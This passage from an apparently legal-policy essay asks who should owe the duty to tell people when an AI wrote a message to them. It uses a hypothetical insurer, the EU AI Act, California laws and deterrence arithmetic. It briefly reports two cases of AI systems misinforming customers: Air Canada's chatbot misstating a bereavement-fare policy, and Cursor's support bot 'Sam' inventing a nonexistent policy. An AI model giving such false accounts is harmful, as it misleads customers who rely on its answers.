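In a case like Maria's, one company develops the AI model, another builds it into an agent, the insurer uses the agent, Maria signs the letter, and an email service or online platform delivers it. The duty to tell the customer should fall on someone who knows the facts, would otherwise gain from silence, and is within reach of the law.

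| Candidate | What it knows | What it gains from silence | Whether the law can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What the model wrote, if it runs the model itself | Little from any one letter | Yes, but not if someone runs a copy of the model at home |
| Provider of the agent | What the agent wrote and often who released it | Sales to customers who want an agent that passes as human | Yes, if it sells openly in the country |
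| Deploying organization | What it uses the agent for and how much time staff have to check | Lower wage costs and undeserved trust | Yes, and the recipient usually knows its name |
| Employee who signs | How carefully they read the letter | Time, credit or the goodwill of a manager | Yes, but they have little money or control |
| Platform that carries the message | Little beyond any marks it can detect | Little from any one message | Yes, if it is large |

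The deploying organization is the best candidate to owe the duty, because it sets the employees' workload and gains most from hiding the result. Hiring a call center should not release it from the duty. The European Commission considers an organization the deployer even if contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control.

Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider instead, but EU law already places a similar duty on some deployers. Deployers that use high-risk AI systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are doing so. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The insurer's complaints agent may not count as high-risk anyway.

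The provider should still have to build in a notice and keep a record, because it can do both for all its customers at once. The provider's duty matters most when people use agents privately, because they are not deployers under the Act.

Model developers and platforms know too little to owe the main duty. The European Commission only encourages them to help, for example by preserving labels. But from January 1, 2027, BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large online platforms to detect whether content carries standard data about its origin. A platform could pass that data on, but it would not know whether Maria had read the customer's file.

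Maria knows that best, but the insurer decides how many letters she must approve. The American insurer Allstate shows how hard it is for outsiders to learn what employees do. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) reports that the company's 15,000 customer service agents use AI to write emails about claims. According to Futurism's *Denied by an Algorithm*, Allstate's chief information officer said that claims staff still check the emails for accuracy "but they're not writing them anymore". Futurism's *Claim Denied* reports that a spokesperson later told the outlet that employees draft and send all customer emails and can choose to use AI to improve clarity. In both accounts an employee sends the email, but they differ on whether the employee writes it or only checks it.

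### Liability without disclosure

A company may be liable for what its AI system tells people even if no law requires it to disclose the AI. An example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot wrote that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused the partial refund.

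Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada did not take reasonable care and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. California has since passed a law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Metaverse Law.

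Both sides in *Moffatt* accepted that the customer had not been chatting with an employee. Air Canada was liable because the answer was wrong, and an AI label would probably not have changed the outcome.

Disclosure adds more when the recipient cannot see the mistake. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and a web page that contradicted it. A customer whose complaint the insurer wrongly rejects has only a plausible letter from Maria and no reason to suspect that nobody opened the file, so they may have a good claim and never find out.

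Customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were in a similar position in April 2025, after the tool started logging them out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that "Sam" from customer support emailed them that this was expected under a new policy. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. Some customers reportedly canceled their subscriptions. The company now labels AI-generated support replies, according to eWeek. A label would have given customers a reason to question Sam's answer before they canceled, though the answer would still have been wrong.

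Companies might also try to use a label as an excuse, arguing that a customer who knew AI wrote the letter should not have relied on it. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A disclosure law should state that a label does not reduce a company's liability for the content of its message.

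### How a built-in notice disappears

Suppose the provider's agent puts "Written by AI" at the top of every draft. An employee copies everything below that line into the insurer's letter template, so the customer receives a letter without the notice.

If nobody properly reviewed the letter, it should probably still disclose the AI, but the provider cannot see that the notice is missing. The insurer can, but Article 50(1) does not require the insurer to restore the notice.

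Contracts can partly solve this problem. The *California AI Transparency Act* requires a large provider that licenses its system to another company to bind that company by contract to keep the system's ability to add disclosures. If the provider learns that the company has removed this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. According to Mondaq, a draft of the EU's code of practice also expected providers to discourage the removal of marks, for example through their terms of use.

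The California law would not help the insurer's customers, although the threat of losing the system within four days is serious. It does not cover text, and it applies when a company modifies the system, not when an employee copies the output. Providers also have little reason to look for violations, because finding one would force them to drop a paying customer.

A better rule would attach the duty to the message as well as to the system. An organization that removed a notice would have to replace it or have someone properly review the message before sending it.

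### A reporting chain for agents

The 1960 broadcast amendments dealt with a similar problem, because the station had to make the announcement but other people knew about the payment. A reporting chain for AI agents could have four steps:

1. The provider gives the organization a record of each message, showing which AI system wrote it, when, and whether anyone opened, changed or released it. The provider keeps a copy.
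2. The employee who approves the message reports what the AI did and what the employee checked. This includes any use of AI tools that the employer did not supply.
3. The organization makes reasonable inquiries by comparing employees' reports with the provider's records and investigating any mismatch.
4. The organization tells the recipient in the message itself.

An organization can get the records in the first step without waiting for a law. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require logging in their contracts with suppliers of AI agents.

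How much inquiry is reasonable should depend on the risk. *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026) explains that the FCC expects more diligence from a station that reports its airplay to music charts than from an all-news station. Similarly, an insurer that sends 400 AI-drafted letters a day should check more than a bakery that occasionally uses AI to answer an email.

The duty is weakest where it depends on the employee's report. If Maria uses the insurer's agent, her report can be checked against the provider's record. But if she pastes a complaint into a chatbot on her own phone, nobody else at the insurer knows, and she may expect to lose her manager's trust by admitting it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties based on provider disclosure do not adequately solve the problem of responsibility spread across many parties. When Maria uses her own chatbot, the insurer does not know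 which provider to ask. The insurer could make honest reports more likely by supplying a good AI tool and asking about AI use for each piece of work, but it could not guarantee them.

### Making concealment unprofitable

Suppose the insurer falsely tells customers that staff check every letter. Real checks would take about 32 more staff hours a day. At €25 an hour over 250 working days, the lie saves the insurer about €200,000 a year.

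To make the lie unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If the gain is €200,000 and the chance is 2%, the penalty must exceed €200,000 / 0.02 = €10 million. If the chance is 25%, it need only exceed €200,000 / 0.25 = €800,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that better detection can make a very large fine unnecessary.

Large fines are also hard to impose. The EU's maximum of €15 million or more for a large company would be enough to deter hidden AI use even with a 2% chance of being caught, but under Article 50(1) the fine would fall on the provider, not the insurer. A start-up that gained €200,000 from hidden AI use and faced a maximum fine of €120,000 would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The European Commission also says that fines must be proportionate, so a €10 million fine is unlikely for leaving a disclosure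 out of a letter.

Audits alone would not raise the chance of detection much unless regulators did far more of them. If audits were the only way to catch anyone and were as rare as Open Payments audits, the chance would be about 0.2% a year, and the penalty in the example would have to exceed €90 million. Provider records and employee reports could probably raise the chance of detection for less money.

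### Fines, orders and other sanctions

A compliance order sets rules for a company's future conduct. iHeart, for example, must report any violation of the decree to the FCC within 15 days of discovering it. An order like this suits a careless company but only weakly deters deliberate concealment, because a company that receives only an order for its first violation keeps everything it has saved until then.

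Retraction removes the benefit gained by concealing authorship. Stern and Lemmens note that after the Supreme Court discovered who had written the article praising Hartford's glass-molding method, it canceled the company's patent as well as the judgment. The equivalent for the insurer would be to reopen every complaint it rejected without a proper review. Reviewing a year's 100,000 letters at five minutes each would take about 8,333 hours and cost about €208,000. This would eliminate the insurer's savings and, unlike a fine, help the customers it had wronged. The insurer would also need to pay a fine, because otherwise getting caught would cost it little more than obeying the rule from the start.

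Losing a contract is a strong threat when the client is powerful and finds out. The Australian government could ask Deloitte to repay part of its fee, and Cursor's subscribers could cancel. The insurer's customers have much less power, because changing insurers does not settle a complaint about an existing claim.

Personal liability can deter people who would not have to pay the company's fine. Stern and Lemmens proposed suing guest authors partly because drug companies already faced much larger claims, so a little more in damages would hardly affect them. In the insurer's case, however, personal liability could easily fall on Maria, whose name is on the letter but who did not choose her workload.

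The iHeart decree is a better model. The compliance officer must certify the company's reports under penalty of perjury. The officer is not personally liable for the company's violations, but can be liable for a knowingly or recklessly false certificate. Under a similar rule, Maria would not be liable for missing an error, but a manager who gave her nine seconds per letter could be liable for certifying that she had checked every one.

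### Late disclosure and employees who report

A company that discovers months of hidden AI use will probably stay silent if confessing costs as much as getting caught. An amnesty could change this, but only if companies already have a realistic fear of getting caught. Suppose the penalty in the earlier example is €1 million, but a company that comes forward only has to give up the €200,000 it gained. With a 25% chance of getting caught, silence costs €250,000 on average, so coming forward is cheaper. With a 2% chance, silence costs only €20,000 on average, so the company would keep quiet.

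The amnesty also needs a deadline, or companies could hide AI use for years and disclose it only when an investigator contacted them. The 15 days in the iHeart decree are a reasonable starting point. The amnesty should cover only companies that come forward before an investigation begins and that reopen the affected cases. EU authorities can already consider cooperation and intent when they set a fine.

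Employees need protection because they may be the only witnesses. Calls to iHeart's hotline go to the company's own compliance officer, and the log must include the caller's identity and job title where available. An employee who fears losing their job should be able to go directly to the regulator. Protection should also cover the employee's own part in the concealment, since Maria cannot reveal the nine-second reviews without admitting that she approved letters she had not read.

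### Which older rules to keep

| Feature of the older rules | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A named person answers for the whole work (journals) | Carry over | The recipient needs someone who can explain or correct it |
| A contributor must meet every condition to be named (journals) | Leave behind | Companies could keep a writer's name off a paper by giving someone else final approval |
| Vague credit for "editorial support" (journals) | Leave behind | It can be true and still hide who wrote the text |
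| Retraction (journals) | Adapt | A private letter needs a new decision, not a public notice |
| Disclosure depends on what the audience expects (advertising) | Adapt | It suits work that people judge as someone's own, but expectations about AI are changing quickly |
| Disclosures must be hard to miss (advertising) | Carry over | A notice in the terms and conditions informs almost nobody |
| Advertisers and endorsers are both liable (advertising) | Adapt | The organization should owe the duty, and employees should be liable only for knowing or reckless falsehoods |
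| The audience learns who paid (broadcasting) | Adapt | An agent should name its principal before a contract, but may not need to while discussing a price |
| People who know about a payment report it up the chain (broadcasting) | Adapt | No court can punish software for failing to report, so the provider must keep records |
| A station need only ask, not investigate (broadcasting) | Leave behind | A station has to question outsiders, but an employer can check its own files |
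| Prison for secret payments (broadcasting) | Leave behind | Much hidden AI use is minor, and fear of prosecution would keep employees silent |
| Companies report payments to a public database (Open Payments) | Adapt | Providers should keep records, but publishing private letters would harm customers |

### The rule applied to the insurer

Under the resulting rule, an organization that uses AI to write to people must say so in every message that no person has properly reviewed. It must also identify itself and give the recipient a way to reach someone who can change the decision.

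Maria checks and signs only the 40 letters a day that refuse large claims. The other 360 carry the company's name and this notice above the first paragraph:

> An AI system wrote this letter for [name of insurer]. No employee checked it before we sent it. If you disagree with our decision, call [number] and a person will review your file.

The insurer may dislike the second sentence, but customers can see from it why they might want to call. The rule would not require a notice on Maria's 40 letters, though the insurer can still say in them that AI drafted them and Maria checked them, if its records support the claim.

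For each letter, the insurer should keep:

- the AI draft and the version it sent, including any notice
- the name and version of the AI system, and the times when it produced the draft and someone released it
- for reviewed letters, who opened the customer's file, for how long, and what they changed
- any challenge from the customer and the result

It should also record how many planted errors Maria catches. iHeart must keep its compliance records for at least three years, but the insurer should keep its own until customers can no longer challenge its decisions. To protect customers' privacy, the provider's copy could contain only the times and a digital fingerprint of each text. The fingerprint would reveal whether the text was later changed, but not what it said.

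Suppose a manager deletes the notice and puts Maria's name back on the 360 unchecked letters sent each day. After 20 working days, 7,200 customers have received a letter that falsely suggests she reviewed their case. The provider's record shows that nobody opened the drafts before releasing them, and Maria can safely tell the regulator. If the insurer's directors discover the problem first and report it within 15 days, the insurer must reopen the 7,200 cases, which takes about 600 hours, but pays no fine. If they keep quiet and the regulator finds out, the insurer must also pay the fine, and anyone who knowingly certified the false reviews is personally liable.
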